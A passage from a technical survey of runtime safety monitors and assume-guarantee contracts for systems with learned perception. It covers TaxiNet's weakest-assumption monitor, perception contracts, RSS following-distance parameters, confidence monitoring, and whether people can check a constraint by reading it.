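A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model, can prove the first premise. The second is infeasible to prove because the network is too large and nobody can describe mathematically which images the camera will produce in every kind of light and weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore turn A into a runtime constraint. A monitor checks each network output and, if it would break A, raises an alarm before the controller acts on it.

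The choice of A determines how often this happens. Assuming that the network is never wrong by more than 3 m is enough to keep the car safe, but stricter than necessary. At 20 m/s, safety requires only that the reading be below 46.3 m, which triggers braking, whenever the true distance is below the 43.3 m needed to stop. A network that reports 150 m as 100 m breaks the 3 m assumption but does no harm.

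The weakest assumption is the one that excludes only harmful behaviour. Păsăreanu and colleagues define it as the assumption A_w for which, given any component N,

N satisfies A_w exactly when M₁ ∥ N satisfies P.

This equivalence means that A_w is sound, because every network that satisfies it keeps the system safe, and as permissive as possible, because every network that keeps the system safe satisfies it. Both properties hold only relative to the model of M₁.

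### The taxiing aircraft as a finite model

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the weakest assumption for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The network takes a camera image of the taxiway and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line. Their industry partner's safety limits require the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

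The model divides both quantities into three intervals. The aircraft's position is "centre" within 2.7 m of the line and otherwise "left" or "right". Its heading is "straight" within about 11.7 degrees and otherwise "pointing left" or "pointing right". The network can thus produce nine different estimates, to which the controller responds with one of three commands:

- It goes straight if the estimate is centre and straight, left and pointing right, or right and pointing left.
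- It turns right if the estimate is left and straight, left and pointing left, or centre and pointing left.
- It turns left in the three mirror-image cases.

Each command has one fixed effect in the model. The aircraft starts at the centre, heading straight. A right turn puts it right of centre, pointing right. Only a left turn is then safe, because going straight takes the aircraft off the taxiway and another right turn pushes its angle past 35 degrees.

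When the estimates are always correct, the model checker finds no way to break either limit. The analysis then drops that condition and allows the network to output any estimate at any time.

### Computing the assumption

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Compose the model M₁ with an error automaton, a small state machine that enters a state called err as soon as the system violates P. Hide every signal that the assumption may not mention, such as the controller's commands.
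2. Propagate errors backward. If a hidden step or an update of the true position leads from a state to err, that state becomes err as well. The network cannot prevent such steps, so the assumption has to exclude the estimate that came before them.
3. Determinise the result. Because some steps are hidden, the same sequence of observations may leave several states possible. The algorithm merges these into one state, which becomes err if any of its members is err.
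4. Complete the machine. Observations that M₁ can never produce lead to an extra state that permits everything, so the assumption places no restriction on them.
5. Remove err and all transitions into it. The remaining machine is the assumption.

If the assumption is restricted to the network's estimates, the resulting machine has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. An estimate affects the transition only through the command it triggers, so three columns are enough to show every transition.

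| Monitor's current state | Estimate triggers left turn | Estimate triggers straight | Estimate triggers right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight (start) | Left, pointing left | Centre, straight | Right, pointing right |
| Right, pointing right | Right, straight | Alarm | Alarm |
| Right, straight | Centre, pointing left | Right, straight | Alarm |
| Centre, pointing left | Alarm | Left, pointing left | Centre, straight |
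| Left, pointing left | Alarm | Alarm | Left, straight |
| Left, straight | Alarm | Left, straight | Centre, pointing right |
| Centre, pointing right | Centre, straight | Right, pointing right | Alarm |

Suppose the network's first estimate is "centre, pointing left", although the aircraft is heading straight. The monitor admits all nine estimates in the starting state, since no single command can break a limit from there. The controller turns right, and the monitor moves to "right, pointing right". If the network now reports "centre, straight", the controller would not turn and the aircraft would leave the taxiway, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the network instead reports "right, straight", the estimate is still wrong, but the monitor admits it because the controller turns left and the aircraft straightens out.

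The assumption is much smaller than M₁, the model it comes from. M₁ has 99 states on this grid. On the finest grid tested, with 101 intervals for position, M₁ has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Computing it took 82 seconds on a laptop. On every grid, the assumption had two states fewer than the number of different estimates the network could give, so its size grew with that number rather than with the size of the model.

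Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute a version of the assumption that includes true positions as well as estimates, and extract from it a list of acceptable estimates for each true position. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, for example, the network must estimate "right, pointing right", "right, straight" or "centre, pointing right". A network that always stays within these lists also satisfies the assumption. Engineers can check a network against the lists using single labelled images, without recording whole runs, and harmless errors do not count as failures. The industry partner uses the lists to work out requirements for the network.

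### A monitor that sees only estimates

The seven-state monitor computes the aircraft's position from the known starting point and the commands given since then, without ever observing the true position. In the model, every command has exactly one outcome, so the computed position is always correct. Access to the true position would therefore not make this monitor any more permissive.

In general, an assumption that can use fewer signals is at least as strict, and often stricter. If the aircraft could start either on the right and pointing right, or on the left and pointing left, only a left turn would be safe in the first case and only a right turn in the second. A monitor with access to the true position would admit the appropriate estimates in each case. A monitor that receives only estimates has to reject them all, because each one is unsafe for one of the two starting points. Step 3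 has this effect because it marks a merged state as err if any member is err. The resulting assumption is empty, so the monitor would reject even a perfect network.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that other sensors could sometimes supply the true position. That would make the monitor more permissive, but its soundness would then depend on those sensors.

### Why an alarm becomes almost certain

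To find out how often the monitor would interrupt the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images from their industry partner and counted its errors. They then added the error rates to the model and analysed it with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. They confirmed that the monitored aircraft never broke either limit, and found that the probability of at least one alarm tends towards 1 as the run gets longer. This was true of both versions of the network they tested, though the probability rose more slowly with the more accurate one.

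The error rates they list for one version show why. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network reported it as pointing left in 30% of cases. From the starting state, this and rarer errors make the controller turn right with probability 0.29. The aircraft is then on the right and pointing right, and the next estimate triggers an alarm with probability 0.26. Carrying the calculation through all seven states gives an average of about 15 steps before the first alarm. Every state can eventually lead to an alarm, so the probability of avoiding one for n steps approaches zero as n grows.

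Within the model, every one of these alarms is justified because the command it prevents would have broken a limit, so a more permissive monitor would be unsound. Reducing the number of alarms requires a better network, a controller that tolerates more errors, or a more detailed model in which one wrong turn does not take the aircraft from the centre to the edge.

### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption depends on the controller and the safety limits, but not on any particular network. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) also uses recordings of a network's actual errors. Its perception contract is a condition on pairs of a true value and its estimate. A pair may satisfy the contract only if the controller, acting on the estimate, keeps the system inside an invariant set when it starts from every state in that set that has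 the true value.

In their main case study, a simulated car follows a lane 4 m wide. Let d be its distance from the centre line in metres and ψ its heading error in radians. The invariant limits how V = √(d² + ψ²) may change from one step to the next:

V(next state) ≤ max(V(current state), ρ).

With ρ = 0, V may never increase. This is too strict near the centre line, where an error of a few centimetres can make the car steer slightly the wrong way. With ρ = 1, V may increase as long as it stays below 1, which still keeps the car in its lane. Astorga and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions. Every recorded estimate preserved the strict invariant in 22 of them and the relaxed one in 30.

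Their learner uses the same counterexample loop that finds barrier certificates. It proposes decision trees that include all the network's recorded harmless estimates, and a solver checks each tree against the invariant. The learner used 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values and found a contract for all 40 regions when the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s. In regions where the network had also made harmful errors, the contract had to admit only the harmless ones, and the search took almost 15 minutes on average.

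One contract covers cars that are 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre line and heading towards it. Let e₁ and e₂ be the signed errors in the estimated position and heading. If e₁ + e₂ is below 0.163, the contract requires only that e₂ be below 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees), so a correct estimate passes. A larger sum, up to 0.415, is acceptable only if a further inequality holds. With a correct heading estimate and a true heading of −0.1 radians, a car 1.15 m from the line meets that inequality, but a car 0.7 m from it does not. Astorga and colleagues consider such contracts readable but doubt that a person could have written them.

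The solver approximates some functions, so it sometimes returned only counterexamples that the tree already excluded. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract in those cases, although they acknowledge that this is not a proof.

They also cannot prove that the network satisfies its contract, for the same reason that Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove their second premise, so they tested the contracts on 800 new simulated runs. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts correctly separated harmless from harmful estimates in 99.9% of cases in the regions without recorded harmful errors and in 88.6% in the others.

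Checking a perception contract requires the true position, so engineers can monitor it only where they have an independent measurement, such as on a test track with position sensors. Monitoring it there catches perception errors that watching the car can miss. In one image, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road. The resulting steering preserved the invariant at low speed but would have broken it at a higher speed, whereas the estimate violates the contract at any speed.

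### From a contract to a corrected reading

On an ordinary road, the monitor has the estimate but not the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore reverses the contract to find, for each estimate, the true states that could have produced it. The car then acts as if it were in the most dangerous of these states. If a reading of 30 m could come from any true distance between 25 and 34 m, the controller receives 25 m.

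The method's safety theorem has three main conditions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, any command that is safe in a more dangerous state must also be safe in a less dangerous one, and the true state must always be among the candidate states. The researchers trained a Bayesian neural network on data from three hours of simulated driving to supply these candidates. The network's weights are random, so repeated queries give different answers, which together form the set of candidate states.

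The test combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 cruise-control scenarios, in which the car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the actual perception networks the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45, and only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, or 73%. Corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe merely by crawling or stopping.

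In the 12 remaining scenarios, the candidates did not always include the true state, which violates the theorem's third condition. On separate test data, they left it out in about one of every 11 readings. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another controller was safe in all 15 scenarios it had previously failed. The researchers had collected the training data with a safe controller, and Wan and colleagues warn that ranges calibrated with one controller may not hold for another.

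### Contracts with probabilities

A contract that holds in most runs can still support a safety argument if engineers know how often it fails. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that attaches two numbers to each contract: a lower bound p on the probability that it holds in a run, and the confidence c in that bound. If two contracts have bounds p₁ and p₂, both hold in the same run with a probability of at least

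p₁ + p₂ − 1,

with confidence c₁c₂. For example, bounds of 0.99 and 0.96, each with 99.9% confidence, combine to 0.95 with 99.8% confidence. The bound on the probability allows for the worst case, in which the two contracts never fail in the same run. The confidence calculation is less cautious, because it requires the evidence for the two contracts to be independent.

The evidence for a contract may be a proof, a series of simulated tests or an explicit assumption. Vin and colleagues applied the tool to a simulated emergency-braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median must also be accurate, because the median of three numbers lies between any two of them. For example,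 if the true distance is 40 m and the radar, laser and camera give 41, 38.5 and 70 m, the median is 41 m.

The two guarantees covered 35% of the simulated situations, where a proof replaced testing, so all tests could go to the remaining 65%. After eight hours of simulation, the lower bound on the probability of keeping a safe distance was 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when the tests covered every situation. For a drone that flies along a wall in wind, the same approach raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%. An AI coding agent wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, and the proof assistant Lean checked them.

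These figures are bounds for a simulated system. They also depend on the sensor guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assumed, and on an assumed 99% probability that the car's brakes slow it as specified. The tool records such assumptions in the safety argument it generates, so a reader can trace the final number back to them.

### Contracts for a missing component

Finding the weakest assumption means working out what a missing part must do, given the rest of the system, which engineers also do for ordinary parts. In contract theory, this requirement is the quotient of the system's contract by the existing part's contract. The reverse operation, composition, gives the contract of two connected parts. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) note in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* that tools could already calculate both operations for logics without time, and they extend the operations to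 GR(1). This is a restricted temporal logic for requirements on the start of a run, on every step, and on events that must keep recurring.

Their running example is again a car that brakes for an obstacle. At the next step, one second later, its speed in metres per second may be at most d − 1, where d is the measured distance in metres. The vehicle follows a commanded speed u with an error of up to 0.5 m/s. The missing supervisor therefore meets the limit if it keeps

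u ≤ d − 1.5.

At 5 m from the obstacle, the controller may command at most 3.5 m/s. The condition depends only on a measurement and a command, both available during operation, so an enforcer could apply it directly.

To reach such a result, the algorithm must eliminate the signals that the missing part cannot read or control. Exact elimination may produce a formula that GR(1) cannot express, so Narter and colleagues compute an approximation that is always sound but may be too strict. In one of their small examples, the exact answer is satisfiable, but the algorithm returns "false", an assumption that nothing can satisfy, because it considers only a few consecutive steps at a time. Running time also rises quickly. In one family of test problems, eliminating two true-or-false signals took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes.

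### What the model must get right

The TaxiNet monitor contains nothing learned from data. The algorithm computes it from the controller, the motion model and the two limits, and the images served only to estimate how often alarms would occur. In a perception contract, a learning algorithm chooses the formula and a solver checks it against a model. The correction method learns its sets of possible states, but no program checks them.

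Any model used must cover everything the real system can do. Astorga and colleagues express this by requiring the model to have a matching step for each step the real environment can take. An extra step in the model can only make the constraint stricter, but a missing step can make it unsound.

The coarse TaxiNet model lacks such steps. It treats an aircraft pointing 10 degrees to the right as heading straight, and it keeps a centred aircraft at the centre for as long as the heading is straight. A real aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s at that angle would drift sideways by 0.87 m every second and leave the taxiway after about nine seconds. If the network kept outputting "centre, straight", the monitor would stay in its starting state and never raise an alarm.

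Adding the missing steps can make a monitor too strict to be useful. Suppose that, in the model, an aircraft going straight can drift one position to either side. After one such step, it may be on the left, at the centre or on the right. Turning left is then unsafe if it is on the left, turning right is unsafe if it is on the right, and going straight is unsafe on either side because the aircraft could drift over the edge. A monitor that receives only the network's estimates would have to reject whatever the network reported next. A sound and useful monitor for this aircraft therefore needs a finer model, an independent measurement of position, or both.

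The model of the controller has to match the software too. Păsăreanu and colleagues' controller listing assigns "go straight" to the estimate "left, straight" instead of "centre, straight". This is apparently a misprint, because their text and their computed assumption both use the correct rule. The same error in the model would have produced a different monitor.

Handwritten contracts depend on their constants in the same way. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta require a car to brake when the distance to the vehicle ahead is at most v²/(2 × 4.6) plus a margin of 1 m. They describe the deceleration of 4.6 m/s² as "eyeballed" from the literature.

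Goyal and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the components' contracts together rule out a crash. Their model treats vehicles as points and advances in steps of one second. They then monitored the contracts in 288 simulated runs of an existing driving agent, 62 of which ended in a crash. The perception contract, which allows an error of 2 m, failed during the final dangerous moments before 58 of the crashes. It also failed at some point in at least 107 runs without a crash, which suggests that it is much stricter than the weakest assumption that would ensure safety. All of the agent's own contracts held in three crashes, in which another car hit the agent's car while changing lanes and dragged it forward. The model did not include such an event.

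## Assumptions about the world and their failure in operation

A car can crash even though every proof about its envelope is correct, because a number used in the proof is wrong for the road. If rain halves the deceleration b from 6 to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 76.7 m to stop instead of 43.3 m. Between these two distances, the car can no longer stop in time, but the monitor still reports that the braking constraint holds. The enforcer brakes at 43.3 m. The car covers 10 m before the brakes take effect, and the remaining 33.3 m slow it only to 14.1 m/s (51 km/h). The monitor evaluated the formula correctly with the correct distance and speed, but none of its inputs depends on the grip of the road.

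### What a following car assumes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of hand-written constraints for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based it on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Because a car surrounded by traffic cannot rule out every collision, RSS requires only that a car never cause one, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive, so engineers can apply it to any controller.

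The rule for following another car compares two stopping distances. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)).

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car needs up to 47 m to stop and the front car needs at least 25 m, so the gap must be at least 22 m.

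If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_f or reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and also proves that it prevents collisions. Neither proof covers a front car that brakes at 10 m/s². That car stops within 20 m instead of 25 m, and the rear car may hit it at 7.7 m/s.

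The rear car cannot measure b_f in advance. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that it can depend on new tyres, upgraded brakes and even the strength of the driver's leg. They also list events that violate the assumptions outright. A boulder may stop the front car instantly, the front car may slide backwards down an icy hill, or another car may cut in too closely.

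Rain affects the braking of both cars. If it halves b_r to 3 m/s² and b_f to 4 m/s², the required gap rises from 22 to 33.8 m. In snow, the front car's tyres may be on a cleared track while the rear car's are slightly to one side, on ice. If only b_r falls to 3 m/s², the required gap is 58.8 m.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses, and they add a term for it. The formula's derivation assumes the front car can brake harder than the rear car, and therefore compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for 0.5 s and then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs less distance to stop, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gains 0.5 m on the front car before it starts braking and another 0.5 m before it becomes the slower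 of the two, so it needs a gap of 1 m.

### Where the numbers come from

The IEEE 2846-2022 standard gives a minimum set of reasonably foreseeable assumptions about how other road users move that a car's safety model must take into account. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. The standard also doesn't specify how a car's operational design domain should affect the assumptions.

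According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard prescribes no procedure for assessing conformity and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe together. For example, one manufacturer might assume that cars brake at up to 6 m/s², while another builds cars that can brake at 8 m/s². With the other values above, the first manufacturer's car would keep a gap of 13.7 m behind the second's, but it would need 22 m.

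*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) uses traffic recordings to derive limits for the standard's assumptions in four traffic scenarios, and ties each limit to a measurable rate of occurrence. The rate makes explicit how often road users exceed a chosen limit. For example, if b_f covers 99.9% of recorded braking manoeuvres, one in 1,000 breaks the assumption. But most recorded braking is gentle, and b_f matters in emergencies, so a limit that covers nearly all recorded braking may still be too low.

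*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, infers acceleration and braking limits from the past movements of surrounding vehicles to avoid the excessive caution of fixed values. The inferred limits may be wrong, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes has shown little about how hard the car can stop. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies that calibrated RSS on recordings of ordinary driving. Values that match average human behaviour may be too lenient for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones.

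### Blocking traffic or losing the guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher b_f covers more of what the front car might do but requires a longer gap. With no limit on b_f, the rear car must treat every car in front as stationary, and the gap in the example grows from 22 to 47 m. They propose that regulators set the values, which may differ between wet roads, ice and snow.

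Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed under different conditions when both cars travel at 25 m/s. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 0.7 g, a gap of 27 m is enough. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, while the front car may stop almost instantly, the gap must be 727 m. A single set of values for all conditions would either impose the longer gap on a dry summer road or be unsound on ice.

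*Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, responds to the criticism that the model would block traffic by including agile driving among its requirements. It also argues that accidents caused by driving decisions would disappear if everyone complied with the model. However, this argument does not establish which parameter values a car should use when it reaches an icy bridge.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small segments, such as "dry and flat" and "icy and steep". Engineers prove the constraint for the worst case within each segment, and the car selects a segment as it drives. If no segment fits, it enters a defensive mode, which usually means stopping. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right segment. The car can use prior expectations as well as measurements to make the selection. For example,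 a ball rolling into the street makes a running child more likely, and a bridge in near-freezing weather may be icy even if the car has detected no ice. Manufacturers could start with a slow, cautious car and add more permissive segments later. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of selecting segments to future work.

Yang and colleagues tested an envelope that adapts to the road in the driving simulator CARLA. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, classifies the road surface, weather and light in the camera image. A table turns the surface into a friction coefficient μ, which is 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads and 0.2 for snow. Poor visibility adds to the required gap. The envelope also takes into account that braking and steering share the same grip:

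√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where a_x is the acceleration along the road and a_y the acceleration sideways. On a wet road with μ = 0.4, the tyres can supply 3.9 m/s² in total. A car that uses 3 m/s² to follow a curve can therefore brake at only 2.5 m/s², which is less than even the wet-road value in the braking example.

In the main test, the car in front braked hard to a stop. Throughout the test, one version of the controller used the values for a dry road and good visibility.

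| Conditions | Successful runs with fixed dry-road values | Successful runs with adapted values |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear day | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Wet road, heavy rain at night | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Snow, clear night | 9 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The fixed gap was usually long enough for the car to stop. In most failures, the car left its lane because the controller steered and braked harder than the surface allowed. In good conditions, the adapted envelope was no more restrictive than the fixed one, and both kept an average gap of about 24 m behind a car moving at constant speed.

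The envelope's soundness now depends on the classifier. After fine-tuning, the model classified the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, but these came from the same simulator as its training images. At that accuracy, a car that classifies the road every two seconds would get the surface wrong about ten times an hour. If it mistakes snow for a dry road, the car is again using the old constraint.

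### Estimating confidence in each assumption

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose estimating during operation how likely it is that the assumptions behind a proof still hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof of its safety depends on six assumptions:

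- A1: The vehicle is in a state from which verification succeeded.
- A2: It moves as the model predicts.
- A3: The error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a limit.
- A4: The errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline stay within limits.
- A5: The detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: The detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

It would be too strict to require all six at once. When the detector reports an obstacle, A5 is irrelevant. When it reports none, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. The proof therefore applies if

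(no obstacle detected, and A1, A2, A4 and A5 hold) or (obstacle detected, and A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 hold).

The formula printed in the paper swaps A5 and A6, apparently by mistake, because the explanation beside it supports the version above. A monitor built from the printed formula would ignore missed obstacles when they matter.

The vehicle cannot observe its true distance from an obstacle, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that an assumption such as A3 holds. Combining these probabilities requires knowing how the assumptions depend on each other. If A3 and A6 each hold with probability 0.7, the probability that both hold is 0.49 if they are independent, but 0.7 if they always fail together, for example because of murky water. Ruchkin and colleagues expect assumptions about the same component to be correlated. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*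 (2021), a follow-up, nevertheless treats the assumptions as conditionally independent. It suggests modelling their dependencies with copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions into one.

If the estimates are accurate, the combined confidence is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a vehicle can remain safe even when an assumption fails. The estimate applies only to the present and does not predict whether a current will strengthen in the next minute. The 2021 proposal is a position paper without experiments, and it does not specify how the vehicle should react when confidence falls.

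Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, estimate confidence in an object detector for automated valet parking from the conditions around the car. They use a Bayesian network, a probability graph that links causes such as fog, darkness and rain to their effects on detection. They also train decision trees on simulated runs to refine the limits of the operational design domain. Some of the resulting rules seem counterintuitive. For example, in heavy rain at more than 57 km/h, the car is inside its domain if visibility is at most 2,615 m and outside it if visibility is better. Gaps in the simulated data might explain such a rule, but an engineer would have to investigate before relying on it.

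### Weakening the guarantee by a planned amount

A component can satisfy an ordinary assume-guarantee contract and still do anything at all once the assumption fails. Kang, Ganlath and colleagues (2024), in *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation*, add a third part to the contract, a weakening operator ω:

ω(d_A) = d_G.

Here d_A measures how badly the environment violates the assumption, and d_G is the most the component may then fall short of its guarantee. If ω is zero, the component must meet the full guarantee despite the violation, and if ω is infinite, the contract is an ordinary one.

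One example is a cruise control system that receives data about the car in front over a network, on the assumption that messages arrive within 100 ms. The system guarantees safety by keeping the time to collision at or above 3 seconds, and performance by repeatedly bringing the gap back to 20 m or less so that traffic flows well. When the delay rises to 500 ms, it exceeds the assumed limit by 400 ms (d_A). An optimiser then searches for the smallest increase in the gap limit (d_G) that still meets the safety requirement if the car in front brakes fully during the additional delay. It returns 2 m, so the car follows at 22 m, and only the performance guarantee is weakened.

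Kang and colleagues tested a similar contract in CARLA, with a safety requirement of at least a 5 m gap. They delayed the distance sensor by 3, 7, 10 or 12 samples and ran each delay once with adaptation and once without. Without adaptation, the car had one collision and one near-collision, at delays of 7 and 10 samples. With adaptation it had neither, but its performance also worsened as the delay grew.

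The optimiser took about 80 ms on average, but it failed to find a solution more often as the delay increased. When it failed, the cruise control returned to its original gap, so the extra margin was least reliable when the assumption was furthest from the truth. A safer design would keep the last increased gap or call the fallback controller. The experiment had one pair of runs per delay, which is enough to show that the method can work but not to estimate how often it does.

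Small violations may not require any weakening, because a system often has a safety margin. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) calculates the largest disturbance that a component can tolerate while still meeting its specification, and builds contracts from the result. The braking car has a similar margin. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, it can still stop if b falls from 6 to 5 m/s², or if the delay τ rises from 0.5 to 0.83 s.

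### Handing over early enough

The system can also respond to a failed assumption by handing control to the fallback controller, but the fallback has to brake on the same wet road. Suppose the car is 60 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s when it detects the rain. The dry-road constraint allows this state. Even if the fallback takes over at once, the car covers 10 m before the brakes take effect, brakes at 3 m/s² over the remaining 50 m, and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

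A handover or a change of envelope is therefore safe only if the current state already satisfies the stricter constraint. A car that expects a wet patch can slow down beforehand to about 14.6 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within 43.3 m even on the wet surface. Koopman and colleagues likewise recommend slowing down before a bridge that may be icy. Yang and colleagues explain that estimating grip from the car's own motion identifies the surface only once the car is on it, whereas a camera can classify the road ahead. For changes that give no warning, such as a cargo spill, the car would have to apply the stricter constraint all the time.

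Ruchkin and colleagues add that a system reacting to low confidence must identify the cause of that low confidence. If murky water has blinded the underwater vehicle's sonar, stopping may be safe. If a strong current has made its motion model wrong, the vehicle may drift into the obstacle after stopping its motors.

### Assumptions that researchers leave unstated

All these responses require someone to have written the assumption down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, November 2025) surveys the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. Li and colleagues searched by keyword for papers from 2014 to 2024 and excluded those that had no clear guarantee or closely resembled a paper already included. The final 104 papers comprised 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance.

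The researchers read each paper for guarantees and the conditions attached to them, looking for the word "assume" and phrases such as "provided that". They excluded conditions that nothing could contradict, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". This gave 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with several labels, and two people labelled a sample of 10–20% to check for consistency.

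| Subject of the assumption | Examples | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The model is accurate; a network's output changes smoothly | 53.8% |
| External conditions | Behaviour of other agents; types of fault; accuracy of a simulator | 19.0% |
| Physical system | Starting states; limits of the actuators; timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | Sensor noise; reliability of object detection | 8.5% |

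Safety was the most common guarantee, but few papers that guaranteed it stated what they required of perception. Papers on systems with neural networks also rarely stated assumptions about the network itself and usually treated it as part of a general model. Many safety guarantees held only from particular starting states.

Li and colleagues warn that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing and perception under their broad label for modelling. Their keywords probably favoured theoretical work over reports of deployed systems, and authors may omit assumptions to save space. The survey therefore covers the assumptions researchers write down, which may differ from those engineers check in practice.

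The assumptions in the survey's examples and in the driving cases differ greatly in how easily a monitor could check them, though the survey does not count how many are checkable. One surveyed paper assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which a simple counter can verify. Checking a car's own braking ability takes more effort, and Koopman and colleagues suggest applying the brakes occasionally to test it. The braking limit of the car in front may remain unknown until an emergency. Assumptions about perception are rarely stated, and they are hard to monitor because checking them, like checking a perception contract, requires an independent measurement.

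## Whether people can check a constraint by reading it

People can sometimes find an unstated assumption by reading the constraint that depends on it. The braking formula contains a deceleration b, so a reader may ask what happens to b in the rain. Researchers often cite this kind of check as a reason to learn constraints as short formulas or decision trees instead of neural networks. However, an easily read constraint may still be hard to check, and programs can check some constraints that nobody can read.

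### Four properties of transparency

Transparency combines four properties, and a constraint can have any one of them without the others.

A constraint has a readable form if a person can work out what it requires from its text. Suppose an engineer finds the rule "brake if d < 40" in old software. Anyone can read it, but there is no record of who chose 40 m, for which car or for what speeds, so the engineer has nothing to check the number against. The software also keeps no log of when or why it brakes.

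A constraint has a traceable origin if people can follow it back to the data, labels and decisions that produced it. For example, if a company archived every recording and software version used to produce a neural network that separates safe states from unsafe ones, it could check whether the recordings included snow. But nobody could read the network, prove it sound or explain its classifications.

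If a constraint's correctness can be checked independently, someone who distrusts the developers can still establish whether it is sound. A certifier who receives only the weights of a neural barrier function and a model of the system can rerun the verifier, even if the developers have lost the training data. However, this check does not explain why the constraint intervenes in any particular case.

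The fourth property is that the enforcer explains its interventions. For example, it might display the collision it predicts whenever it brakes, even though the prediction comes from an unverified network of unknown origin. It displays nothing when it wrongly allows a dangerous action, which is a more serious error than braking unnecessarily.

### The argument from readability

The case for learning formulas or trees usually runs as follows:

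1. The learned constraint is short.
2. A reader can therefore tell which behaviour it admits.
3. The reader can then judge whether that behaviour is safe.
4. An engineer or certifier can rely on this judgement.

Researchers have seldom tested this argument on people. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and no paper involved anyone but its own authors in interpreting the resulting formulas.

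Learned constraints can be short, like the formulas mined for the car-following task, although decision trees for the same task were much longer. But even a short formula can allow many different behaviours. For example, infinitely many runs satisfy G(d > 5 and d < 15).

### Telling what a formula admits

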